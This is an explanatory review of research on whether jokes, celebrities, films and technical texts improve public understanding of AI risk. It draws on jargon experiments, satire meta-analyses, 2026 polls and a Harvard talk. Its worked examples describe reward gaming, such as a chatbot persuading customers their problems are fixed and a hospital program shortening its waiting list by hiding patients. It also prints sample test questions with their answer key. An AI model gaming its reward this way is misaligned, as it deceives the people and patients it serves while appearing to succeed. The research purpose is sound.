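# Humour, Celebrity and Entertainment Compared with Technical Communication in Public Understanding of AI Risk

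## What is being compared, and what would count as better understanding?

People who want the public to understand the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to explain them. Some publish careful explanations in research papers, expert reports or plain-language articles. Others use jokes, films, videos and celebrities because they think hardly anyone reads the papers. Their critics answer that a comedy or thriller can leave an audience more frightened but no better informed.

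The risks range from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most research on humour and celebrity concerns other subjects (climate change, health, politics, advertising). People on both sides of the dispute also tend to use "understanding" loosely, to mean either knowledge or worry.

### The methods

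Humour is a communicator's attempt to amuse, and mirth is the amusement a person reports when the attempt succeeds. *Wit meets wisdom*, by Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, reports an experiment with cartoons about AI that a fictional scientist had posted on Twitter. The researchers measured mirth separately because a joke can fail to amuse. They also distinguish Horatian satire, which is gentle and playful, from Juvenalian satire, which is harsh and accusing. Their Horatian example is *The Simpsons* spoofing the cliffhanger of a 1980s soap opera, and their Juvenalian example is Stephen Colbert mocking the president's approval ratings at the 2006 White House Correspondents' dinner. A Horatian cartoon about AI might show an engineer baffled by her own chatbot, while a Juvenalian sketch might accuse named executives of risking other people's lives. Frank and colleagues tested only Horatian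 satire, to reduce the risk of a backlash, so their results provide little evidence about the Juvenalian kind.

Anthropomorphic humour gives human traits to animals or objects. It comes naturally to people joking about AI, but it can mislead audiences. A cartoon robot with a grudge suggests that the danger comes from ill will, which most technical accounts of AI risk do not require.

In celebrity endorsement, a well-known person lends a name, face or voice to a claim. Famous scientists are difficult cases because an audience could be reacting to their expertise or their fame. Entertainment framing places a risk inside a story, film, series, game or show that people choose for pleasure. It need not be funny, and much of it is grim.

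Humour, celebrity and entertainment can be compared with two kinds of message that people often confuse. A plain serious message is a non-humorous text or talk in everyday language, such as a newspaper explainer. Technical communication explains a subject in specialists' own terms and states the mechanisms, conditions and uncertainty. Most experiments on humour compare it with a plain serious message, and few compare it with anything like a technical paper, although people usually have the latter comparison in mind when they argue about the matter.

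### The outcomes

Comprehension is what a person can correctly state or infer about a claim after receiving the message, and researchers measure it with test questions. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand, and it can rise while comprehension stays the same. Trust, in this literature, mostly means source credibility, or how expert and trustworthy the audience judges the speaker to be. Liking the speaker is different from trusting them. Frank and colleagues asked whether their scientist seemed warm and friendly, and whether the Twitter conversation was a legitimate source of science information, but they report no test of what people learned from it.

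Concern is how likely or serious a person judges a risk to be, or how worried they say they are. Salience is how high an issue ranks among all the problems a person thinks important. Campaigners care about salience because, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, elites and institutions largely settle policy on issues that rank low with the public. Support for policy is another outcome, and people can favour a law without caring much whether it passes.

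A hypothetical respondent, Ruth, shows how these can diverge. Before the experiment, she rates her worry about AI at 3 out of 10. When an interviewer asks what could go wrong, she answers, a little vaguely, that a computer might chase whatever its makers reward and miss what they really wanted. She then watches a thriller in which a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate its makers and attacks them. Her worry rises to 8, and she feels she understands the subject much better. Asked again what could go wrong, she says that computers will become conscious and turn on us, and she would support a ban on robots with human faces.

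After the film, her concern, perceived understanding and support for a policy have all risen, but her comprehension has fallen. The policy she now supports would not address the problem she described at the start. A campaign that counts worried people would call the film a success, even though a teacher marking her answers would not.

"Better understanding" should therefore mean better comprehension. More concern is not automatically an improvement, because whether Ruth ought to be at 3 or at 8 depends on how large the risk is, which specialists dispute. If someone has overestimated a danger, a good explanation should lower their concern.

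### Five parts of a risk claim

A test of whether people understand a claim about risk needs to specify what they should understand. An informed person should be able to state how the harm would come about, under what conditions, how likely it is, when it might occur, and what experts dispute about it.

One example of an AI risk is that a system pursues the goal its training rewarded rather than the goal its developers intended. Developers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train a system by rewarding a measurable stand-in for it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to fix customers' problems might reward it each time a customer clicks "solved". Fixing problems earns clicks, but so does persuading people that their problems have gone away, so training can strengthen either behaviour, even if the chatbot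 is not conscious, malicious or broken.

The conditions are that the score leaves out something that matters and that the system is capable enough to find behaviour that exploits the omission. For serious harm, the system also needs access to things it could do damage with, such as money or other computers, and the people in charge must fail to notice or be unable to stop it in time. Someone who knows these conditions can see where a safeguard would go.

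Small failures of this kind are already a common nuisance in machine learning, but no calculation of the probability that one will grow into a catastrophe is generally accepted. When that might happen, if it ever does, depends on how fast systems gain ability and how much freedom their owners give them. Experts disagree mostly about whether small failures will lead to large ones. They dispute whether more capable systems will understand their developers' intentions better or only exploit the score more cleverly, and whether human checking can keep up.

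Four questions could test whether a message had conveyed this.

1. A hospital trains a scheduling program by rewarding it whenever the recorded waiting list gets shorter. The program starts to delay entering new patients on the list. Why? (a) A fault in the code is overriding its training. (b) It has become hostile to patients. (c) Its training rewarded a short list, and delaying entries shortens the list. (d) An outsider has taken control of it.
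2. Which step would do most to prevent this? (a) Buying the program a faster computer. (b) Having staff count the waiting patients themselves, and rewarding the program on that count. (c) Making its messages more polite. (d) Giving it control of more departments.
3. Which statement fits present knowledge best? (a) Failures of this kind happen only in films. (b) Small failures already happen, and nobody can give a reliable probability or date for a catastrophic one. (c) Experts have calculated that a catastrophe will come within ten years. (d) Experts have shown that a catastrophe is impossible.
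4. Two specialists agree that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal. Name one thing about this risk on which they might still disagree.

The answers to the first three questions are (c), (b) and (b). The fourth is open, and a marker would accept an answer such as whether testing before release would catch the problem. The questions deliberately use a hospital instead of the chatbot, so somebody who has memorised the chatbot story will still struggle unless they understand the mechanism. Ruth would probably pick 1(b) after her thriller.

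The choice of questions can also bias a comparison. Questions taken from the wording of a punchline give the group that heard the joke an advantage that has little to do with understanding, and questions about minor details in a technical paper do the same for the group that read it.

### Compared with what?

"Humour works" is an incomplete sentence until one knows what the other group saw, and there are three common possibilities.

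If the comparison group saw nothing, a difference between the groups shows that the message had some effect, but not whether the humour or the information caused it. People who watched a funny video about AI would very likely score higher on a comprehension test than people who watched nothing, but so might people who watched a dull one.

Comparing a funny message with a serious one that carries the same information isolates the effect of the humour. Frank and colleagues showed their control group a post with the text, hashtags and image altered to convey the same information without the joke, and the posts differed in length by no more than six words. But the serious version was also a tweet, so we can learn little from the result about how the cartoon would compare with a ten-page report.

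The third comparison, between a funny message and a technical text, is closest to the decision a communicator faces. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the two differ in length, vocabulary, detail and the effort they require, as well as in humour. If readers of the technical text score lower, the cause may be jargon, in which case a plain, serious rewrite would have done as well as the comedy. The best design would include humorous, plain and technical messages and use the same comprehension test for everyone.

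The same difficulty affects the other methods, because each possible comparison would answer a different question. An experimenter can compare a celebrity with an unknown speaker, an expert or a text with no speaker, and can compare a film about AI with a documentary, an unrelated film or no film.

### Reading the studies

In a study with random assignment, chance decides which participants see which message. The groups are then alike on average in everything except the message, so a reliable difference between them afterwards is evidence that the message caused it. A before-and-after study questions the same people before and after they see the message. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot separate the effect of a film from the effect of a news story in the same week, or of having already seen the questions.

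Mediation analysis estimates how much of a message's effect works through an intermediate step, such as a cartoon causing mirth, which in turn leads people to like the scientist. The second link is the weak point because researchers can randomly assign people to see a cartoon but not to be amused by it, and those who laughed may already have been readier to like the scientist. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their own mediation results as correlational, not causal.

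Three statistics describe how large an effect is. d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average person in the higher group outscores about 58% of the lower group. The correlation r shows how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Eta squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that is associated with which group a person was in.

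Frank and colleagues report an eta squared of .013 for mirth, meaning that the kind of post people saw (one of four) accounted for 1.3% of the variation in how funny they found it. In an experiment with two equal groups, that would correspond to an r of about 0.11 and a d of about 0.23. With 2,212 participants, even an effect this small is easily statistically significant. Mirth is the first thing a joke should change, so if the cartoons barely altered how amused people were, nobody should expect them to have had large effects on later outcomes.

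### Where the public starts in 2026

American polls from the autumn of 2026 found an audience that was already worried. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll with different wording, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The figures are compatible, since a person can be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks improbable. But a campaigner could quote either as the level of public concern, and experiments that use different wordings to measure concern will be hard to compare.

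More familiar harms worry more people. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was the greater worry, 52% chose people using AI to do harm. Another 33% chose harm by autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which is the answer that mainly covers the wrong-goal risk.

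Whether concern is growing depends on the question asked. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern and a party gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worry about technology making their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Yet the share who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March.

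Support for regulation is already so high that a message can do little to raise it. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% hold that view and only 8% think the pace is too slow. By contrast, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

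Salience looks quite different. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology, while 30% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so some answers about it may be counted under jobs or elsewhere. The September poll is also dated some weeks earlier than most of the other polls. Still, the low figure fits the five-country survey of June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, in which AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

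Surveys get much larger numbers when they prompt people about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half the respondents were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, although 73% were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres, the buildings that house the computers, were a major factor for over half of voters in November's midterm elections, but not the most crucial issue. A voter can oppose a data centre because of its effect on local resources and have no view on whether AI systems will pursue the wrong goals.

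These polls provide almost no evidence of what people know, because their published findings concern what people fear, favour and trust. A respondent could call extinction a high risk without explaining how it would happen, so the 33% may include both people who could answer all four questions above and people who are thinking of Ruth's thriller.

Audiences have also heard more about AI risk since Frank and colleagues collected their data in October 2020, using a cartoon about self-driving cars. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and reports of such incidents have run through this year's news. Many people would now take a joke about an AI system escaping its makers' control as a comment on the news, though most would have seen it as science fiction in 2020. This exposure also complicates the simplest comparison, between a message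 and no message, because a control group in 2026 has already been getting messages about AI risk for months.

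## What do serious warnings about AI achieve on their own?

Judging whether a joke improves a warning about AI requires knowing what the warning does without it. Since 2023, researchers have tested serious messages about AI on more than 16,000 people and recorded what they believed, feared or favoured. Older experiments, mostly on other technologies, examine the more basic obstacle of specialist vocabulary.

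### Technical vocabulary

People who prefer jokes to papers often complain that papers are unreadable, and the evidence largely supports them. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 Americans three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some participants read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and others read the same information in simpler words. Participants rated how easy the text felt to read on a seven-point scale. The plain version averaged 5.27 and the jargon version 4.57 (d of about 0.7). The wording accounted for 11% of the variation in these ratings, a far larger effect than Frank and colleagues' cartoons had on amusement.

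Writers who cannot avoid a term usually define it. Bullock and colleagues let a random half of their participants see definitions by moving the mouse over underlined terms, but this made no difference to how easy the text felt. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, concluded in an Ohio State University news release that defining terms is not enough. The result is narrower than that, because readers had to choose to open the definitions, and those who didn't were reading undefined jargon. Reading a definition could also help someone answer a question correctly without making the paragraph feel easier, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure comprehension directly.

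Shulman and the same colleagues reported in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020) that jargon also lowered people's interest in science and their perceived understanding of it. The two articles probably describe the same experiment, since both report 650 participants and their topics overlap, so they should not count as independent confirmations. The drop in perceived understanding is also hard to judge, because people who said they felt less informed after reading about "vigilance decrement" (the way attention fades during a long watch) may have been right.

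The effect of jargon on concern depends on the purpose of the text. Bullock and colleagues' paragraphs introduced new technologies and gave one sentence to their possible risks. Readers who found the paragraphs hard to read resisted them more and rated the technologies as more dangerous. By making the text easier to read and so reducing this resistance, plain wording lowered perceived danger by about 0.1 of a point on a seven-point scale. A campaigner who rewrites a technical paper in plain English therefore cannot assume that readers will be more worried.

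Warnings may work differently, because a reader who resists a warning is resisting the claim that something is dangerous. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested 393 Americans during the first weeks of the pandemic lockdowns, giving each a text about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy. Jargon made the flood and emergency texts harder to read, and readers who struggled found the message less credible. Jargon did no detectable harm to the COVID-19 text. Shulman and Bullock's explanation is that people will make the effort when a matter is urgent. Pandemic vocabulary may also have become familiar by then from the nightly news.

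Few people name AI as the country's biggest problem, so most probably see it more as they see floods than as they saw the first weeks of a pandemic. But someone alarmed by that morning's news about AI might read a technical account more patiently.

### Headlines and articles

Few people meet AI risk in a technical paper anyway. They see headlines, videos and news articles, and researchers have tested all three.

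According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis gave 500 American and Dutch participants articles or videos about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. The study had no comparison group, and the Observatory itself campaigns on the subject. One of the study's measures of awareness was also biased towards finding an effect, because it counted anyone who raised their estimate as more aware but anyone who lowered it as unaffected. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so even a video that had no effect would have appeared to make some viewers more aware.

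The study is now mainly of historical interest. When the Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, more than 90% left AI out. By the autumn of 2026, many Americans told pollsters they feared extinction by AI, though the pollsters had brought up the idea.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi examined this claim in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods recorded beforehand, involving 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none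 at all. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across topics.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February 2024 experiment, and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point version of the question in June, ratings rose by 0.31 points, about half as much relative to the scale. The ten-point result could easily have been chance after the researchers adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered.

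Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In February it rose a little. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore a little stronger than their article, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

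Rating scales also don't make people choose between risks. A respondent can give both extinction and bias a nine, but a legislature has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human, makes a similar distinction. It interprets the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from other risks, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

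Longer texts appear to change people's views more. In May 2024, American researchers surveyed 3,165 people, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. A control group read only a one-sentence definition. The risk article covered everyday matters such as jobs, medical care, surveillance and schooling. It lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the benefit article raised them, and it increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. In an earlier experiment, other researchers used a single sentence warning that AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read nothing.

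As a side effect, people who read the risk article had slightly less faith in science than the control group, by 0.22 points, when asked whether science overcomes problems or replaces old ones with new ones. The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, and the control group had no article to skip. This left more patient people in the groups that read an article, which may explain some of the difference.

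### Frightening and hopeful versions

A serious warning can be bleak or encouraging. Johanna compared the two tones in her Oxford master's dissertation. She describes the study under her first name on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through deliberate misuse or through systems getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

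The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found it less credible than the others, which limited its effect. A communicator who frightens people may therefore lose some of their trust.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna found that support depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work, which the hopeful article gave them more reason to believe. The fearful article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to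 say they would read or talk about the subject.

The dissertation is unpublished, and Johanna warns readers that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so the effects of tone and content can't be separated. The hopeful article described what people are doing to reduce the risk, which a gloomy article could also have done. Her results are a reasonable guide to what a better experiment should look for.

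### An evening at Harvard

Soares gave a much longer warning at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

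*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

The change was smaller than the medians suggest. People chose from seven ranges, so when the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, it jumped by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match across both surveys, 61% gave the same answer both times, 33% gave a higher one and 7% gave a lower one.

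Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the fifteen people who said they had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they hadn't known much before.

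A survey without a control group can still show that answers changed. The event lasted about an hour, so a news story is unlikely to have caused the change. However, the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from other influences, such as a confident speaker, a sympathetic crowd and a wish to give the expected answer. Keeping the answers anonymous helps with the pressure to give the expected answer. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the matched sample, and people who were unimpressed may have been less likely to fill in a second survey. Both authors also appeared on stage at the event.

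The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. Kestin and Soares learned how willing listeners respond to an hour of argument. Most of the people a comedian hopes to reach would not have come to the talk, even though it was free.

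### Do extinction warnings fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. They argue that people become defensive when reminded of death, have poor intuitions about exponential growth, and find little in their own lives that resembles an AI takeover. They take all three ideas from research on other subjects. Their own evidence is a message test, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI.

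In October 2025, researchers recruited 1,063 Americans through online panels and asked each of them 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. The set contained three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent would have seen each message about three times, alongside different messages. The researchers could then use a technique called maximum difference scaling to work out how strongly people preferred one message to another. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

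Trippenbach and colleagues describe this as finding out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but participants didn't have to do either. The test also had no control group and no measure of opinion beforehand, so it produced a ranking but did not measure how much any message would change what a person does. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages would have led people to act or none would.

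Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better, although existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups.

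The message about jobs was the most compelling of the four shown on screen, but it may lead people to retrain rather than protest. In the study's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Existential risk came last even though many people worry about it. The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, for the finding that about 60% are concerned about losing control of AI. Unless the wording of the questions made the difference, people are about equally concerned about these themes but find messages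 about some of them much more compelling than others.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, which campaign on AI or help others to campaign, and their paper recommends a campaign strategy. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test. But they do not seem to have wanted warnings of extinction to do badly, since they regard the danger as real and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

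These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential headlines, compared with no headlines, increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Johanna's fearful article increased support for a pause compared with no article. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with messages about jobs and children, and people preferred the latter. A warning about extinction can raise concern about extinction and still be a poor way to recruit working parents.

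The broader claim that extinction warnings have failed depends on a lack of public response. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" after prominent warnings, and that searches about AI and suicide rose much more sharply after news reports of teenagers' deaths. But people can worry about something without searching for it, and the researchers call the search data limited. We also do not know how much attention AI would have received without the warnings. Their case is fairly strong on what gets people's attention first, but weak on whether extinction messages change minds.

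They hope that anger about familiar harms will lead to general safeguards, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, which would also reduce the catastrophic risks. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. The strategy could achieve all its political aims even if none of the people it mobilised could explain why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal.

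### Opinion is not comprehension

None of these studies of AI messages tested whether people understood a risk. Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and how likely and serious those outcomes were. The study with mock news articles measured expected effects, support for AI and trust in science, and Johanna asked about risk, emotions and policy. The Harvard survey and the American and Dutch study asked for probabilities, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked for preferences.

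After watching the thriller, Ruth would have counted as a success in most of them. At Harvard, she would probably also have reported more confidence, as 35% of the matched audience did. The increase was largest among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares suggest that higher confidence reflects greater clarity, which might be true after an hour with a knowledgeable speaker and a critical moderator. But Ruth was also more confident after the film, and only a test question would distinguish the two cases.

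Technical language can produce the same false confidence as a film. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of their explanations were circular, such as the claim that sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can result in visible light. Adding technical terms to these explanations raised their average satisfaction rating by about 0.7 of a point, from a low 2.8, although people did not find them any more comprehensible. Invented terms had this effect too. Their evidence suggests that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it.

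When an explanation already described each step from cause to effect, adding jargon did not make it more satisfying to readers and made the text seem harder to understand. This fits the earlier jargon experiments, which also used informative texts. It also suggests how technical writing about AI could mislead people without stating anything false. A reader who learns that a system pursued the wrong goal "because of goal misgeneralisation" may feel she has learned the cause, although the term is mostly a name for what went wrong.

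Cruz and Lombrozo found that this satisfaction fell when people tried to answer a follow-up question or had to write an explanation of their own. When they wrote an explanation, satisfaction with circular explanations that used jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with plain circular ones rose slightly. The studies of AI warnings could easily have included a similar exercise by asking people to explain in a sentence or two how the harm would come about.

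## Do people learn more when the explanation is funny?

For decades, researchers have compared what people learn from comedy and from serious material, mostly using political satire and classroom lectures. On average, people learn from a funny message, but there is little evidence that they learn more than they would from a serious one with the same information.

### How a joke could help or hurt

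Most accounts of humour start from incongruity, a clash between what an audience expects and what it gets. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026) describes a two-step model in which listeners first notice the incongruity and then resolve it by working out how it makes sense. The set-up is often a plain statement of fact, and the punchline makes them reinterpret it.

The hospital program in the test questions above was rewarded in training for shortening the waiting list. A comedian might say, "The hospital told its new program to get the waiting list down to zero. It managed it by Friday. On Monday somebody plugged the phones back in." Listeners expect a shorter list to mean that patients have seen a doctor, so the unplugged phones surprise them. To get the joke, they have to realise that patients who can't get through never join the list, so cutting off the phones earns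 the same reward as treating people. Working out the mechanism for themselves may help them remember it. They may also have paid more attention because they enjoyed the joke.

If the comedian says that the program ran the list for a week and then asked for Wednesday afternoons off to play golf, listeners get the joke by drawing on a stereotype about doctors. They learn nothing about rewards from it, and while they are thinking about golf they are not thinking about the surrounding explanation. People can work on only a little new material at a time. Psychologists call the demand on this capacity cognitive load, and call it extraneous when it comes from something other than the material people are meant to learn.

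Even the phone joke can fail, because someone who doesn't know how the program earns its reward may decide that it unplugged the phones out of laziness or spite. *A Study on Instructional Humor* summarises a theory that humour helps students only if they notice the incongruity, resolve it, want to learn and can follow the lesson. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach beginners about AI risk with jokes, because the people most likely to get a joke about a mechanism already know how it works.

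An audience might also learn the fact in a joke's set-up while dismissing the punchline, as Miczo and Zhao point out in an earlier version of their review. That would suit a joke about an opinion poll, where the set-up contains the news. In the phone joke, the set-up reveals only that a hospital has a new program, so a listener who dismissed the punchline would miss the part worth learning.

### Satirical news

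The largest body of evidence comes from satirical news, which mixes information and opinion with entertainment. Burgers and Brugman's meta-analysis, *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), statistically combines the results of 70 studies with 22,969 participants. It separates studies that compared satire with a control message, which had no information or irrelevant information, from studies that compared it with regular news of similar content. People learned more from satire than from the control messages, but not more than from regular news.

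The two results come from different comparisons. Suppose people score 1.5 out of 4 on a test about AI risk after watching a cookery clip, 2.5 after a satirical sketch about AI and 2.5 after a news report with the same facts. A campaigner who would otherwise say nothing can raise scores by a point by showing the sketch, but rewriting an existing news report as comedy would not improve comprehension.

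Burgers and Brugman used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Their result is an average over many programmes and audiences, so some satire may teach better than the news and some worse. They found no average advantage for satire, but this does not show that satire and news teach equally well. Still, with this many participants, they would probably have detected a large, general advantage.

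Burgers and Brugman emphasise differences between audiences and formats, but these concern persuasion and don't show who learns most. Satire persuaded Republicans more than other voters, and students more than the general population. It was also more persuasive on television than online or in print, and when its targets were social actors, such as politicians.

People enjoyed satire more than regular news, but they were also readier to discount its message as just a joke. A comedian could reasonably conclude from the audience's faces that a show had gone better than a lecture would have, even though a test afterwards might show no difference in learning.

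Even if people learn only as much from comedy as from the news, comedy is useful if it holds the attention of people who would have ignored the news. Experiments that assign people a message can't detect this advantage, because the experimenter has already secured their attention. Chmel, Savin and Delli Carpini tested attention directly and found that people paid more attention to political news accompanied by satirical memes than to news with other pictures or none. However, the effect was greater among people who were already more interested in politics. If AI memes work the same way, they will increase attention most among people who already follow the subject.

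These findings apply only partly to AI. The meta-analysis compared satire with regular news, which is plain and serious, so it does not show how satire compares with a technical paper. Political satire also tends to be about people and institutions the audience already recognises, whereas a joke about a misdirected reward has to introduce the idea and make fun of it at the same time.

### Humour in the classroom

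Teachers usually want to explain a concept, so their humour is a closer match for explaining AI risk. Bell's *Can Funny Lectures Foster Learning?* describes an experiment in which Garner randomly assigned participants to watch three recorded lectures on statistics and research methods, either with or without humorous segments. Those who saw the humorous segments recalled more. But some of these segments were humorous examples, so the extra examples, rather than the humour, may have improved recall. A fairer comparison would have given the other group serious examples of the same points.

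Other studies have produced conflicting results. *Teaching and learning with instructional humor*, a review of five decades of research, describes an early study in which a teacher used three jokes to illustrate concepts in each lesson for a semester. Those students earned higher marks than students taught without humour, and the result was the same in a second course with a different professor. In other studies, humorous examples and cartoons helped students remember material six weeks later, even when there was no clear benefit at first. Another long study, however, found no relationship between a teacher's use of relevant humour and students' final scores. The review suggests that humour may work slowly, through repeated exposure. If so, short experiments will underestimate its effect, and a campaigner's single comic video is unlikely to help people learn as much as a semester of jokes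 did.

Students often enjoy funny lessons more, even when they don't learn more from them. In one classroom study, students found humorous lectures more engaging than serious ones, but their knowledge test scores rose at almost the same rate after both. In another study, 96 undergraduates watched animations of brain cells with or without humour. The humour did not improve learning, though it did not appear to harm it either.

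Surveys can overstate how much humour helps people learn. *Punchline with(out) purpose* cites a survey by Bieg and Dresel of 985 secondary school students in Germany, in which students who saw their teacher as more humorous also tended to see the teaching as clearer. These impressions are closer to perceived understanding than to comprehension. Students may also find a teacher funnier because they can follow the lesson.

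### Interesting but irrelevant

Research on "seductive details", the psychologists' term for interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson, gives a firmer reason for caution. Examples include funny jokes, cat videos and background music. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis by Sundararajan and Adesope of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students. Students whose lessons contained such details did worse on tests than students whose lessons did not. One of the university's examples is a lesson on how lightning forms, interrupted by the story of a strike that killed 16 people at a church in Rwanda. Students might remember the story but lose track of the explanation.

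*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, found a harm of g = −0.16, based on 177 results from 50 studies. The statistic g is d corrected for small samples, and this value means that an average student who had the irrelevant details would outscore about 44% of the students who did not. The harm was greatest for comprehension, followed by recall and then transfer, which is the ability to apply an idea to a new case. The details appeared to do harm mainly by adding extraneous cognitive load, which fits the golf joke example. This meta-analysis probably includes many of the same studies as the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

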